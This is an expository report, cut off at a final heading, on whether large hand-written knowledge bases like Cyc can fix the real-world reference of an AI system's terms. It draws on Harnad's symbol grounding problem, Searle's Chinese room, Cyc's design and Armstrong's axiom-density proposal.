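# Whether pre-specified knowledge bases can ground an AI system's reference to real-world concepts

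## The question and the terms it needs

A knowledge base is a store of formal sentences about the world that people write in advance and anyone can inspect. Since at least the 1970s, AI researchers have used knowledge bases to supply computers with facts, some specialist and some so obvious that people seldom state them, such as that all trees are plants. A program can reason with these sentences, for example by deriving that the thing in the yard is a plant from "all trees are plants" and "the thing in the yard is a tree". It only has to match the symbol "tree" by its shape in the two sentences, and the derivation would work equally well if both used "T417" instead. This raises the question of what makes the program's symbol "tree" stand for trees.

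People who read the sentence hardly notice the problem because they already know the English word. The program has no such knowledge, and it is unclear whether more sentences of the same kind could make up for that. If written sentences could determine what a system's terms refer to, people might hope to give an AI system their values by writing down what they mean by "harm" or "a worthwhile life". Otherwise, a system might contain thousands of true sentences about harm while its term "harm" referred to something else.

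### The vocabulary of a knowledge base

Many knowledge bases draw on the notation of first-order logic, in which "all trees are plants" is written ∀x (Tree(x) → Plant(x)), meaning "for every x, if x is a tree, then x is a plant." "Tree" and "Plant" are category terms. An ontology is the list of categories and relations that a knowledge base uses, with the rules that connect them. A small ontology for gardens might contain the categories Tree, Plant and Garden, the relation "grows in", and a rule that only plants grow in gardens.

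An axiom is a sentence entered into a knowledge base as true, rather than derived from other sentences. For example, "All trees are plants" is an axiom if somebody typed it in, but "The thing in the yard is a plant" is not if the program derived it. Axioms can help a program interpret language. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, took English instructions about a virtual world of blocks, cones and balls. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one of its axioms, that two blocks cannot be in the same place at the same time, which let the program discard any reading of a sentence that required this. SHRDLU's word "block" referred to something definite only because Winograd's code linked it to virtual objects inside the same computer. Code cannot link "tree" to real trees in quite the same way, because they are outside the computer.

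Reference is the relation between a term and the thing or class of things it picks out. The word "Paris" refers to the city of Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a map of Paris arguably does too, so reference is not limited to words.

An interpretation assigns things in the world to the terms of a knowledge base, and it fits if it makes every axiom true. Formally, an interpretation I assigns a set of things to each category term. The axiom about trees is true under I exactly when I(Tree) ⊆ I(Plant), that is, when every member of the set for "Tree" is also in the set for "Plant". The intended interpretation, the one the knowledge base's designers had in mind, assigns the set of trees to "Tree" and the set of plants to "Plant", and it fits. But an interpretation that assigns the set of dogs to "Tree" and the set of animals to "Plant" also fits. So does one that assigns the empty set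 to "Tree", because the empty set is a subset of every set.

The LessWrong post *thoughts on the frame problem and moral symbol* gives four axioms. A person is alive at time 0. A gun is unloaded at time 0. The gun becomes loaded at time 1. If the gun is loaded at time 2, the person is not alive at time 3. Most readers conclude that the person dies, but this does not follow, because no axiom covers what happens to the gun between time 1 and time 2. The axioms keep the same form if "alive" becomes "happy", "loaded" becomes "surprise", and time is counted in days. A woman who hates surprises is happy on day 0, nobody surprises her that day, somebody surprises her on day 1, and a surprise on day 2 would make her unhappy on day 3. Most readers now conclude that she is probably fine on day 3. They reach opposite conclusions because they know that guns do not unload themselves and that surprises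 do not carry over to the next day, and they bring that knowledge to the English words.

Adding an axiom that whatever is loaded at time 1 is still loaded at time 2 would exclude the reading about surprises. The proposal examined here rests on the hope that adding many such axioms would exclude nearly every unintended reading.

### Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room

Symbol grounding means connecting a system's symbols to what they stand for through something other than more symbols. For example, a child can learn the word "tree" while a parent points at trees. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem for machines in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the interpretation of a formal system could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

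Harnad strictly defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape. The system must also be "semantically interpretable", meaning that someone could systematically assign a meaning to all of it. A knowledge base with a program that draws inferences from it fits this definition well. But interpretability is a weak property, since a printed book has it too, and nobody supposes that the ink refers to anything without writers and readers.

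To show what is missing, Harnad imagined a person who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. In one version, the learner already speaks another language, which makes the task difficult but perhaps possible. People have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, though only with the help of a first language and experience of the world. In the other version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought the task was then impossible, and he held that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

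When the dictionary argument is applied to knowledge bases, axioms take the place of dictionary entries. A later paper on the same analogy, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), adds the qualification that the regress stops if enough of the defining words already get their meaning from elsewhere. The argument therefore counts against definitions as the only source of meaning, but leaves open what they can do for a learner who already understands some words.

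Harnad credited the underlying idea to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer as a person would, because Schank's group had given it a representation of the kind of information people have about restaurants. This representation was, in effect, a small knowledge base of common sense.

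Searle then imagined himself in the computer's place. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching characters by shape. The people outside call the batches the script (the restaurant knowledge), the story and the questions, and they call the rules the program. By following the rules, Searle hands out characters that pass for a native speaker's answers, but he still understands no Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1999 summary in which he describes the boxes of symbols in the room as "a data base".

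Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle responded by having the man memorize the rules and the symbols, so that no part of the system remains outside him. In English, he would know that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he would know only that one squiggle follows another. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle noted that this concedes that symbol manipulation needs help from causal contact with the world, but he denied that adding such contact would be enough for understanding. The camera's signals would reach the man as further symbols or, in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), as "just more Chinese".

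Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary support different conclusions, but they are easy to conflate. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which rightly extends the worry to sentences of first-order logic, places the dictionary inside the room. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle was concerned with understanding, which he left unexplained, and that he doubted whether any program could have it. Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols could have meaning of their own, and he thought it had an answer.

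Harnad's answer was to start from perception. A system would form internal copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, and would learn to filter from them the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" would then attach to whatever passes the filter. If the system learns "stripes" in the same way, someone can then define "zebra" for it in words alone, as "horse" & "stripes", and in principle it could recognize a zebra at first sight. "Horse" and "stripes" are grounded terms, which perception, examples or use already tie to the world, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from them. Harnad therefore accepted written definitions, provided that they rest on terms the system acquired by other means.

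### Three uses of "grounding"

The word "grounding" has since spread to other problems, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of it. Three are likely to cause confusion here. Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation pick out a thing in the world, as "Paris" picks out Paris. Sensorimotor grounding is a link, inside one system, between a word and representations of perception or movement, as when "football" is linked to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Epistemic grounding is a link between expressions and stored information. MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infectious blood diseases, had epistemic grounding because it searched a knowledge base of medical rules to suggest a diagnosis. A present-day language model has it when it looks up facts in an external database before answering.

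This report is not about epistemic grounding, although the term "knowledge base" appears in definitions of it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026), for example, uses the term in its definition. A chatbot that takes its answer about oaks from a stored article may well make fewer mistakes about them. But the article consists of more words, and it does not help settle what the chatbot's own term "oak" refers to.

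The relation between reference and perception is more contentious. Coelho Mollo and Millière object to Harnad that linking the word "horse" to a sensory image only ties one representation to another, and does not explain how the image comes to be about horses. The objection has force against anyone who thinks the image carries meaning by itself, but Harnad did not quite think this. He wrote that an internal copy of a horse no more means a horse than the picture in a camera does, and he relied on the causal path from horses to the system and on what the system can then do. It seems best to treat perception as one candidate for what fixes reference, and to leave open whether it is sufficient or even necessary.

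Axioms supply another of the five kinds of grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding. A word gets part of its meaning from its relations to other words, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "male". One of their examples, "for every x, if x is red then x is coloured", has the same form as the sentence about trees. Cojocariu rejects their claim to have solved the problem for language models, but agrees that only referential grounding connects words directly to things in the world.

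### What a term refers to, and what the system does with it

Two questions need separate answers throughout. One is what a term refers to. The other is whether the system's behaviour follows that thing reliably.

If a gardening robot whose term "tree" refers to trees applies the term to a tall plastic tree in a shopping centre, it makes a mistake, which is evidence of poor reliability. But it is a mistake only because the term refers to trees. If the term referred to tree-shaped objects, the robot would be right. In a Brains Blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require any good theory of what AI systems represent to explain how error is possible.

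A system can also behave reliably when its terms have the wrong reference, or when it has no terms at all. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but, as Harnad observed, the rule it appears to follow is not written anywhere in it. In a town where every tall green object happens to be a tree, a robot whose "tree" stood for tall green objects would behave correctly. It would go wrong only after moving to a desert full of cacti. Good performance in familiar surroundings is therefore limited evidence about reference.

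How much a system's reliability shows about reference depends partly on one's philosophy. Harnad proposed that a system's behaviour fixes the interpretation of its symbols if the system meets his definition of a symbol system and can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. On that view, complete reliability would also settle reference. Searle's room is meant to show that flawless answers don't establish whether a system understands. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats symbol grounding as a practical, empirical matter, and anyone deciding whether to trust a system will probably sympathize. A participant in the discussion below the LessWrong post put the practical worry as "will the decisions be wonky?" Even so, one can't count errors in the use of a term without knowing what the term is supposed to refer to.

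Consciousness is a separate issue. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system could have internal states that represent things in the world without having a mind or understanding language. One can therefore study both questions without deciding whether Searle was right about machines.

### The proposal

The proposal under test is to train an existing AI system, which already has some grounded terms, on a large set of common-sense axioms. The hope is that so few interpretations would fit both the axioms and the grounded terms that the system's other terms would have to refer to what the people who wrote the axioms intended.

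The proposal comes from the LessWrong post with the gun and the surprises. The post suggests taking the axioms from Cyc, a project to write down all of common sense in formal sentences, and adding material from the internet. Unlike Harnad's learner, who has only a dictionary, the system starts with some grounded terms, so Harnad's argument does not refute the proposal as it stands. The post's author still thought the proposal was unlikely to work, though perhaps worth investigating. The author suggested that "Bill Clinton was stuck up a tree" might end up with few possible meanings, but was less sure about "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life".

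## What Cyc contains and how its terms were given meaning

The proposal would take its axioms from Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His company, Cycorp, took over the work in 1995. If any hand-written set of axioms is large and varied enough to test the proposal fairly, it is probably Cyc.

### Why Lenat wrote common sense down

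Lenat wanted computers to learn by reading and by generalizing from data, but he thought they would need common sense before they could do either. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) illustrated the problem with a sentence about police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same either way, so readers must be drawing on what they know about police and demonstrators. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not replace that knowledge.

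Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd set out to write about a million axioms by hand. They hoped that programs could then start collecting further knowledge from text in the mid-1990s. He recalled that they thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

The axioms had to cover what ordinary texts leave out, and Lenat described the work as automating "the white space in documents". For example, people have to be awake to eat, and they cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half produces two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half does not produce two tables. Lenat pointed out that even children's encyclopedias omit such facts, because stating them would probably confuse or insult another person.

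Later results weakened part of this argument. The Winograd schema challenge, a test developed after Lenat's article, uses pronouns that seem to need common sense to resolve, like the one in his sentence about the police. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, acknowledge that programs now do well on it without any explicit store of common sense. They add that the knowledge inside language models is mostly implicit, which makes it hard to guarantee how and when a model will use it. So hand-written axioms were not necessary for reading, though people can still inspect them in a way that they cannot inspect a language model. Lenat's article recommends axioms as an aid to reading and inference, but it doesn't claim that they settle what terms refer to, as the proposal requires.

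### Constants, assertions and rules

The sentences of Cyc are in a formal language called CycL. Its basic terms, or constants, begin with the characters #$, as in `#$Dog`. The sentence "all trees are plants" becomes `(#$genls #$Tree-ThePlant #$Plant)`, where `genls` relates a collection to a larger collection that includes it. Another relation, `isa`, places an individual in a collection. Cyc's developers call every sentence in the knowledge base an assertion, whether it states a particular fact or a general rule. Rules contain variables, which begin with a question mark. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, give the rule that defines `genls`, which in slightly simplified form is:

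```
(implies
  (and (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)
       (isa ?X ?TYPE1))
  (isa ?X ?TYPE2))
```

In words, if the first collection falls under the second, everything that belongs to the first also belongs to the second. The inference engine, the part of Cyc that draws conclusions, can use this rule to classify the tree in the yard as a plant.

CycL can express more than first-order logic, including what people believe or want. It also has functions that build new terms from existing ones. For example, `LiquidForm(nitrogen)` refers to liquid nitrogen without a separate constant for it. There are therefore many more possible terms than constants that people have entered.

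Lenat's peanut butter shows how little it can take to enter an everyday fact. Matuszek and colleagues describe two collections whose members are themselves collections. `ExistingStuffType` corresponds to mass nouns such as "butter", and `ExistingObjectType` to count nouns such as "table". If a collection is a type of stuff, then any portion of one of its members is also a member, down to some level of fineness. With simplified names, the entries could be:

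```
(isa PeanutButter ExistingStuffType)
(isa Table ExistingObjectType)
(isa Lump1 PeanutButter)
```

If somebody adds that Half1 is a portion of Lump1, the inference engine can derive that Half1 is peanut butter. The limit on fineness stops it from deriving the same about a single molecule. The engine can't derive that half of a table is a table, but it would need a further rule to derive that it is *not* one. The general rule about stuff has to be written only once, and one more entry extends it to sand or milk. But because the rule is so general, these entries would all remain true if `PeanutButter` stood for mud and Lump1 for a lump of it.

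Other assertions restrict how people can combine terms. The relation `biologicalMother`, for example, takes an animal in its first place and a female animal in its second. These restrictions, which Matuszek and colleagues call argument constraints, let the software reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number", which is grammatical but absurd.

Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues describe a related check in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*. The software would block an entry saying that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture, because another assertion states that no animal is a manufactured product. The check compares the new sentence with older sentences, not with Witbrock himself, so it can only be as good as what people have already entered about him.

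### Contexts and defaults

Many of Cyc's assertions have exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness they can see neither. Lenat's team handled this by assigning each assertion to one or more contexts, or microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that share assumptions, such as that people are healthy and sighted and that there is enough light. Some microtheories cover everyday situations such as weddings, camping trips and driving, and one could cover a story with vampires. An assertion can move to another context only if any assumptions the two contexts don't share move with it.

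Even within its context, an assertion normally holds only by default. At first, Lenat's team attached a numerical certainty to each assertion, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They kept such numbers only where they had real statistics. Elsewhere, the inference engine collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them, sometimes using assertions that one thing is more likely than another.

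This complicates the idea that an interpretation fits a knowledge base if it makes every axiom true. Matuszek and colleagues accept that formal inconsistency is hard to avoid in a very large knowledge base written mostly by hand, and Cycorp's *Technology Overview* presents consistency within each context, rather than across the whole, as a deliberate choice. If the assertions contradict one another, no interpretation makes them all true. Reading each assertion as a claim about its own context avoids the contradiction, but then the contexts need interpreting too. Defaults also rule out fewer interpretations than strict rules do. "All birds fly" rules out every interpretation in which any member of "bird" cannot fly, while "birds normally fly" allows exceptions such as penguins and may also allow interpretations in which "bird" includes many things that are not birds.

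### What connects a constant to the world

CycL can quote a term to distinguish it from the concept it stands for. The sentence "all dogs are mammals" uses the term `Dog` to describe dogs, while a sentence about who created the term and when has to quote it. Without quoting, the program might conclude that an employee of Cycorp created dogs. Quoting lets Cyc hold sentences about its own symbols, but it doesn't give those symbols reference. Even a sentence stating that the quoted term refers to dogs would contain terms that need reference too.

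In practice, people who work with Cyc rely on English to understand its terms. They can tell roughly what the constant `Dog` is for from its name, and an English comment often makes a term's meaning more precise. According to the comment on `SocialGathering`, people waiting for an elevator are not usually an example, even though they share a purpose, because nobody expects them to talk to each other. This helps a human reader classify a difficult case, but the inference engine handles the comment only as a string of characters attached to a term.

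Cyc also contains an English lexicon, which links words to constants so that software can translate between English and CycL. Witbrock and colleagues used it in a tool that suggested facts based on web pages. For example, the tool searched pages about cafés for nouns that matched constants, then suggested facts about what cafés sell. In an hour, human reviewers considered about 609 suggestions and accepted 414 as true.

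Databases also connect Cyc to the world. Lenat described prototypes in which Cyc helped to work out what a column in somebody else's database meant, such as one labelled "INC", with a user confirming the answer where necessary. This lets changes in the world affect Cyc's answers. When a hospital clerk records a new patient, a query that draws on the hospital's database may return a different result. Harnad's learner had no such link. But the link depends on the clerk recognizing a patient and on somebody confirming which Cyc constant matches the column.

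People also make the final check on the axioms. Witbrock and colleagues had a program generate about 300 rules from facts already in Cyc, and in early trials a reviewer could judge about 20 rules an hour. Only 7.5 per cent were correct as they stood, and another 35 per cent needed minor editing. Reviewing generated rules still compared well with having human experts write them, which they did at about three an hour. But a rule counted as correct when a person who already understood its terms read it and agreed with it.

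The constants therefore refer to things, at least in the sense that words in a reference book do. The people who write and use them intend `Dog` to stand for dogs, and they correct sentences that would be false of dogs. This is close to what Harnad meant by meaning that is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads. This dependence on people also matters for the proposal, because copying Cyc's axioms into another system's training data would leave the reviewers, clerks and database links behind. Only the English in the names, comments and lexicon, among the connections described here, could go with the axioms.

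Lenat gave perception little part in Cyc. In his 1995 article, he listed the things his team had to represent to write down common sense. The list includes causality, time, space, belief and emotions, but not perception. Where his applications involved sensory input, other programs handled it. For example, Cyc would check whether a speech recognizer's output made sense, and it helped people find images by their captions. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the psychologist Gary Marcus described deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, as "mainly about perception", and Cyc as a serious effort to deal with the inference involved in everyday reasoning. Cycorp claims that Cyc "understands" such things as culture and emotions, and defines the word as "represents fully". That amounts to assuming that Cyc's terms refer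 to these things, since a sentence represents emotions fully only if its terms already refer to them.

### Size and cost

In *Cyc: toward programs with common sense* (1990), Lenat, Guha and colleagues aimed for a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms. Cyc has grown a great deal since then, but the published figures remain well below that.

| Date | Constants or concepts | Assertions | Effort so far |
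|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 (Lenat) | About 100,000 | About 1 million | A person-century |
| Mid-2000s (Matuszek and colleagues) | More than 250,000 | More than 2.2 million | About 900 person-years |
| About 35 years after the start (Cycorp) | About 1.5 million | More than 25 million | More than 2,000 person-years |

The last row comes from the company's own marketing, which also puts the cost of building the system at a quarter of a billion dollars. The effort figures are hard to compare. Between the first two rows, effort grew about ninefold while assertions little more than doubled. Between the last two, effort roughly doubled while assertions grew more than tenfold. Some of this may be due to new tools, and some is probably due to different ways of counting.

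Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. Instead of roughly a million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons", it used about a thousand entries such as "surgeons are doctors" and one general assertion that any two occupations are more or less unconnected unless one is a special case of the other. Including all million would make the knowledge base far larger but would exclude hardly any more interpretations. Cyc's size is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it constrains the meaning of its terms.

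### What outside tests found

Independent tests of Cyc are scarce. The best known is Project Halo, which Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) presented as a step towards a "Digital Aristotle", a system that could answer and explain questions across the sciences. In 2002, the company Vulcan began a six-month pilot in which Cycorp and two other teams each built a knowledge base for a limited part of a first-year college chemistry syllabus. The three systems correctly answered between 30 and 50 per cent of the related exam questions, including some their builders had not seen in advance.

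This was an encouraging result for a new approach, but the test mainly measured inference in one specialist subject, and common sense was at most a small part of it. The score also could not establish what the terms referred to, because the derivations depend only on the shapes of the symbols.

The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who wrote a report on Cyc in 1994, called for more objective measures of its progress. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a critic described the report as "a pretty big black eye" and thought it clear that Cyc, which then had half a million rules, was not yet useful for applying common sense. This second-hand verdict is weak evidence, but it suggests that doubts about Cyc's usefulness arose early.

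By 2016, Lenat was more confident. He told MIT Technology Review that one reason for selling Cyc through a new company, Lucid, was "the doneness of Cyc", and that most of what remained to add was in specialist fields such as finance or oncology. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, and with financial firms to detect insider trading. In one case, the system inferred that two people knew each other because an organizational chart showed that they had sat next to each other several years earlier. The examples illustrate what common-sense rules can add to a database, but they come from the seller and include no error rates. Marcus observed that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy and that little had been said publicly about it for a decade.

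### Hand-built knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Work on Cyc has continued since Lenat's death, according to Chaudhri and colleagues, whose article came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers. Lenat ended his 1995 article by asking how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and he predicted that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri and colleagues don't think it has done so conclusively. They credit neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts with much of the progress on tasks that Lenat planned for Cyc, such as translation and grammar correction. But they argue that applications such as robot planning and fact-checking still suffer from the lack of a general store of knowledge that people can verify.

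They attribute Cyc's limited influence partly to restricted access. OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of Cyc, and by 2017 Cycorp no longer offered it. The workshop therefore favoured a new resource under a permissive open-source licence, probably run by a nonprofit foundation, with modules that engineers could install as easily as ordinary software. Each piece of formal knowledge would come with a record of its source, such as a text, image or video. If a module about trees came with images of trees, the images would connect it to the world in a way that Cyc's axioms alone do not, although these records are meant to establish trust rather than reference.

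The workshop also left open how a formal theory could distinguish different senses of the same word. For example, "contains" means something different in "a bottle contains wine" and "wine contains alcohol." People can tell the two senses apart from context, but Chaudhri and colleagues know of no similar mechanism in current formal theories.

OntoAgent, a current system from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses a hand-built ontology. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) reports that after three decades of work the system has about 9,000 concepts, averaging 16 properties each, and a lexicon of about 30,000 English word senses. The verb "bake", for example, maps to the concept PREPARE-FOOD, with the constraints that the food is a baked good and the instrument is an oven. "Cook" maps to the same concept with different constraints. The ontology is much smaller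 than Cyc, but its builders designed it specifically for interpreting language.

Because writing entries by hand is slow, Nirenburg and colleagues tried using a language model, Claude 4.5, to propose them. They gave it the ontology, the lexicon and 1,780 checked examples of sentence meanings. The test text was a short set of instructions for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. OntoAgent found six unknown words, two familiar words in unfamiliar senses, and the compound "power panel". The model proposed nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, and all passed automatic checks against the ontology.

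Such checks can establish little about reference. The model mapped "fuse" to the existing concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with some added constraints. Both devices interrupt a current, but a fuse melts and needs replacing, while a circuit breaker can be reset. The new concept POWER-PANEL then listed circuit breakers and a door among its parts, though the instructions were about a fuse. This passed because the ontology requires a device's parts to be physical objects, and a circuit breaker is one. Nirenburg and colleagues accept an existing concept if it is good enough for the inferences a task needs, and this one may well have been. But a sailor who relied on the entry to decide whether to reset or replace the part could get the wrong answer.

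Nirenburg and colleagues describe the experiment as an initial test of viability that did not measure accuracy at scale. They also note that shipboard maintenance has a concrete vocabulary and that they have not yet tested the method on abstract concepts.

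## Whether enough axioms leave only one interpretation

The hope behind the proposal is that each new axiom removes some unintended interpretations, so a set as large as Cyc's would leave almost none. LessWrong's *Symbol Grounding* index lists the post that made the proposal under Stuart Armstrong's name, dated 11 March 2013. Armstrong also wrote the 2020 post that treats symbol grounding as a practical matter.

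### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong began with the frame problem, which is the problem of what happens to everything that a formal description doesn't mention. Twenty years earlier, Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, had called it a symptom of the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong saw a similar connection and drew a more hopeful idea from it. His argument has four steps, the last of which he left implicit:

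1. Axioms fit every situation that has the right form, so on their own they don't determine which situation they describe.
2. An axiom that is true of the intended situation but false of another excludes the other.
3. Cyc, the internet and some grounded terms would together exclude nearly everything except what people intended.
4. An AI system trained on all of this would therefore use its terms to refer to what people intended.

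The gun and the surprises illustrate why form is not enough. In symbols, where ¬ means "not" and the numbers are times, the two sets of axioms are:

| The gun | The surprises |
|---|---|
| alive(0) | happy(0) |
| ¬loaded(0) | ¬surprise(0) |
| loaded(1) | surprise(1) |
| loaded(2) → ¬alive(3) | surprise(2) → ¬happy(3) |

The columns differ only in their words. Each describes two properties at four times, so there are eight yes-or-no facts and 2⁸ = 256 possible histories. The axioms about the gun allow 24 of these. The person is dead at time 3 in 16 of the 24 and alive in the other 8.

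Adding the rule that what is loaded stays loaded, or loaded(1) → loaded(2), leaves only 8 histories, and the person is dead at time 3 in all of them. The rule also excludes the reading about surprises, because a surprise on day 1 does not imply another on day 2. Armstrong observed more generally that a rule of the form X(i) → X(i+1) can apply to being dead but not to being happy.

The axioms still allow other interpretations. Suppose "alive" means a dam is intact, "loaded" means it has a crack, and time is counted in years. The dam is intact in year 0 and has no crack. A crack appears in year 1, and if it is still there in year 2, the dam will burst by year 3. Cracks in dams don't close by themselves, so the added rule is true of the dam. A further rule that whatever is not alive stays that way would also be true of it. To exclude the dam, someone would have to connect "alive" to other terms,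 such as "breathes" or "eats", and those terms would need interpretations too.

In the discussion below the post, one reader replied that researchers in automated planning had solved the frame problem twenty years earlier. They write one axiom for each property, listing everything that can make it true or false. For example, a gun is loaded at the next moment if and only if somebody loads it now, or it is already loaded and nobody fires or unloads it. Armstrong accepted this as a solution to the formal problem, but doubted that anyone could list all such changes in a complicated real system.

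Another reader objected that everyday concepts don't allow rules this strict. Even "the dead stay dead" would fail if somebody brought a person back to life. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a single exception makes a strict axiom false under the intended interpretation, which then no longer satisfies the full set of axioms. The risk grows with the number of axioms. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of having no exceptions, independently of the rest, 1,000 axioms would have about a 37 per cent chance of all being true.

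Accepting any interpretation that makes most of the axioms true might readmit the reading about surprises, which makes four of the five axioms about the gun true. Armstrong agreed that it was a further problem to account for formal systems that track real concepts only approximately, or only within the usual bounds of human experience.

### Suggestive names

Axioms can seem to settle more than they do because people read the English words in them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized this habit in researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

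Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, describes the paper as funny but with a serious purpose, to keep AI credible by ending mistakes caused by sloppy thinking. According to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell adopted McDermott's name for the habit, "wishful mnemonics", for one of the fallacies she finds in present-day thinking about AI.

McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. A program of the time might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing the second term with G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked "much more dubious". In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) replaced the remaining names too, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody who saw only that expression could tell whether it concerned hamburgers, apples or happiness.

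He turned this into a general test of knowledge: whether someone could regenerate a belief after losing it. If somebody deletes "seven plus six is thirteen" from a program, the program can compute it again if it can add, but not if it only stored the fact. Similarly, a person who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognize the next beaver whatever it is called, but a person who has only heard facts about beavers may not.

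One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single sentence easily fails this test. But the same symbols occur in many sentences. If a system also holds that waves produce interference patterns and that light produces them, it could recover the lost belief that light is waves. It would be making a reasonable guess, not a deduction, since other things might produce such patterns too. The guess works just as well with the names removed. Someone who reads that G1 produces G3 and that G2 produces G3 may suspect that G2 is a kind of G1 without knowing what any of them are. So the fact that other sentences can restore a lost link between symbols doesn't show that they can restore a link to light itself.

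*Truly Part of You* also contains a point that favours axioms. It cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that someone who thinks "beavers" are pure white, weigh 300 pounds and live in deserts has no beliefs about beavers, not even false ones. If Davidson was right, a system's term can't refer to beavers unless enough of the sentences the system accepts using that term are true of beavers. This would make having enough true sentences necessary for reference, but the proposal works only if it is also sufficient.

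### Dense axioms and intended interpretations

The idea that many interlocking axioms could give terms their meaning is older than Cyc. According to McDermott's *A critique of pure reason* (1987), Patrick Hayes circulated his "Naive Physics Manifesto" in 1978. Hayes called for an all-out effort to formalize common sense in first-order logic, and a small community took up the suggestion. He wanted to study the axioms without building programs that used them, so he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth, in which a sentence is true or false under an interpretation.

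The manifesto proposed to solve the problem of meaning with density, that is, with many axioms connecting each term to many others. A term with only one axiom can mean almost anything, and further axioms narrow the possibilities. For example, if the only axioms about "liquid" are that liquids pour and take the shape of their container, the term could stand for dry sand. An axiom that liquids soak into cloth excludes that reading, provided that "soak" and "cloth" already have their intended meanings. Armstrong's argument applies the same reasoning on a larger scale.

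Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, made the idea more precise and more modest. He started from the relations that people have in mind, which he called a conceptualization. For blocks on a table, he treated the relation "above" as a function that gives the correct list of pairs of blocks for each possible arrangement, because the list changes when a block moves. An intended interpretation of the word "above" assigns it the list for one of those arrangements.

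He then defined an ontology as a set of axioms chosen so that the interpretations that satisfy them approximate the intended ones as closely as possible. He expected it to usually admit other interpretations too. Even the exact set of intended interpretations would be only "a weak characterization" of the conceptualization, one that "just excludes some absurd interpretations". This is partly because a list of pairs need not show which state of the world it came from, so one can't always recover the function from the lists.

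Guarino was concerned with joining information systems, where the extra interpretations have practical consequences. Two ontologies may share interpretations that fit their axioms even though they share no intended ones. For example, one shop might use "price" for the amount before tax and another for the amount after tax. An axiom that every product has exactly one positive price fits both uses, so software that compared only the axioms would find no disagreement. Guarino concluded that agreeing on one general ontology at the start was better than relying on the overlap between separate ones.

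Guarino suggested getting closer to the intended interpretations by writing more axioms or by adding objects and relations, such as the locations of the blocks, from which a program could derive which block is on which. He called an ontology "perfect" if it exactly fitted the intended interpretations of such an enriched vocabulary. But his definition identifies those interpretations with a function from words to the relations people have in mind. It therefore assumes that the words have their reference before anyone writes an axiom, which is what the proposal has to explain.

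### A world of three objects

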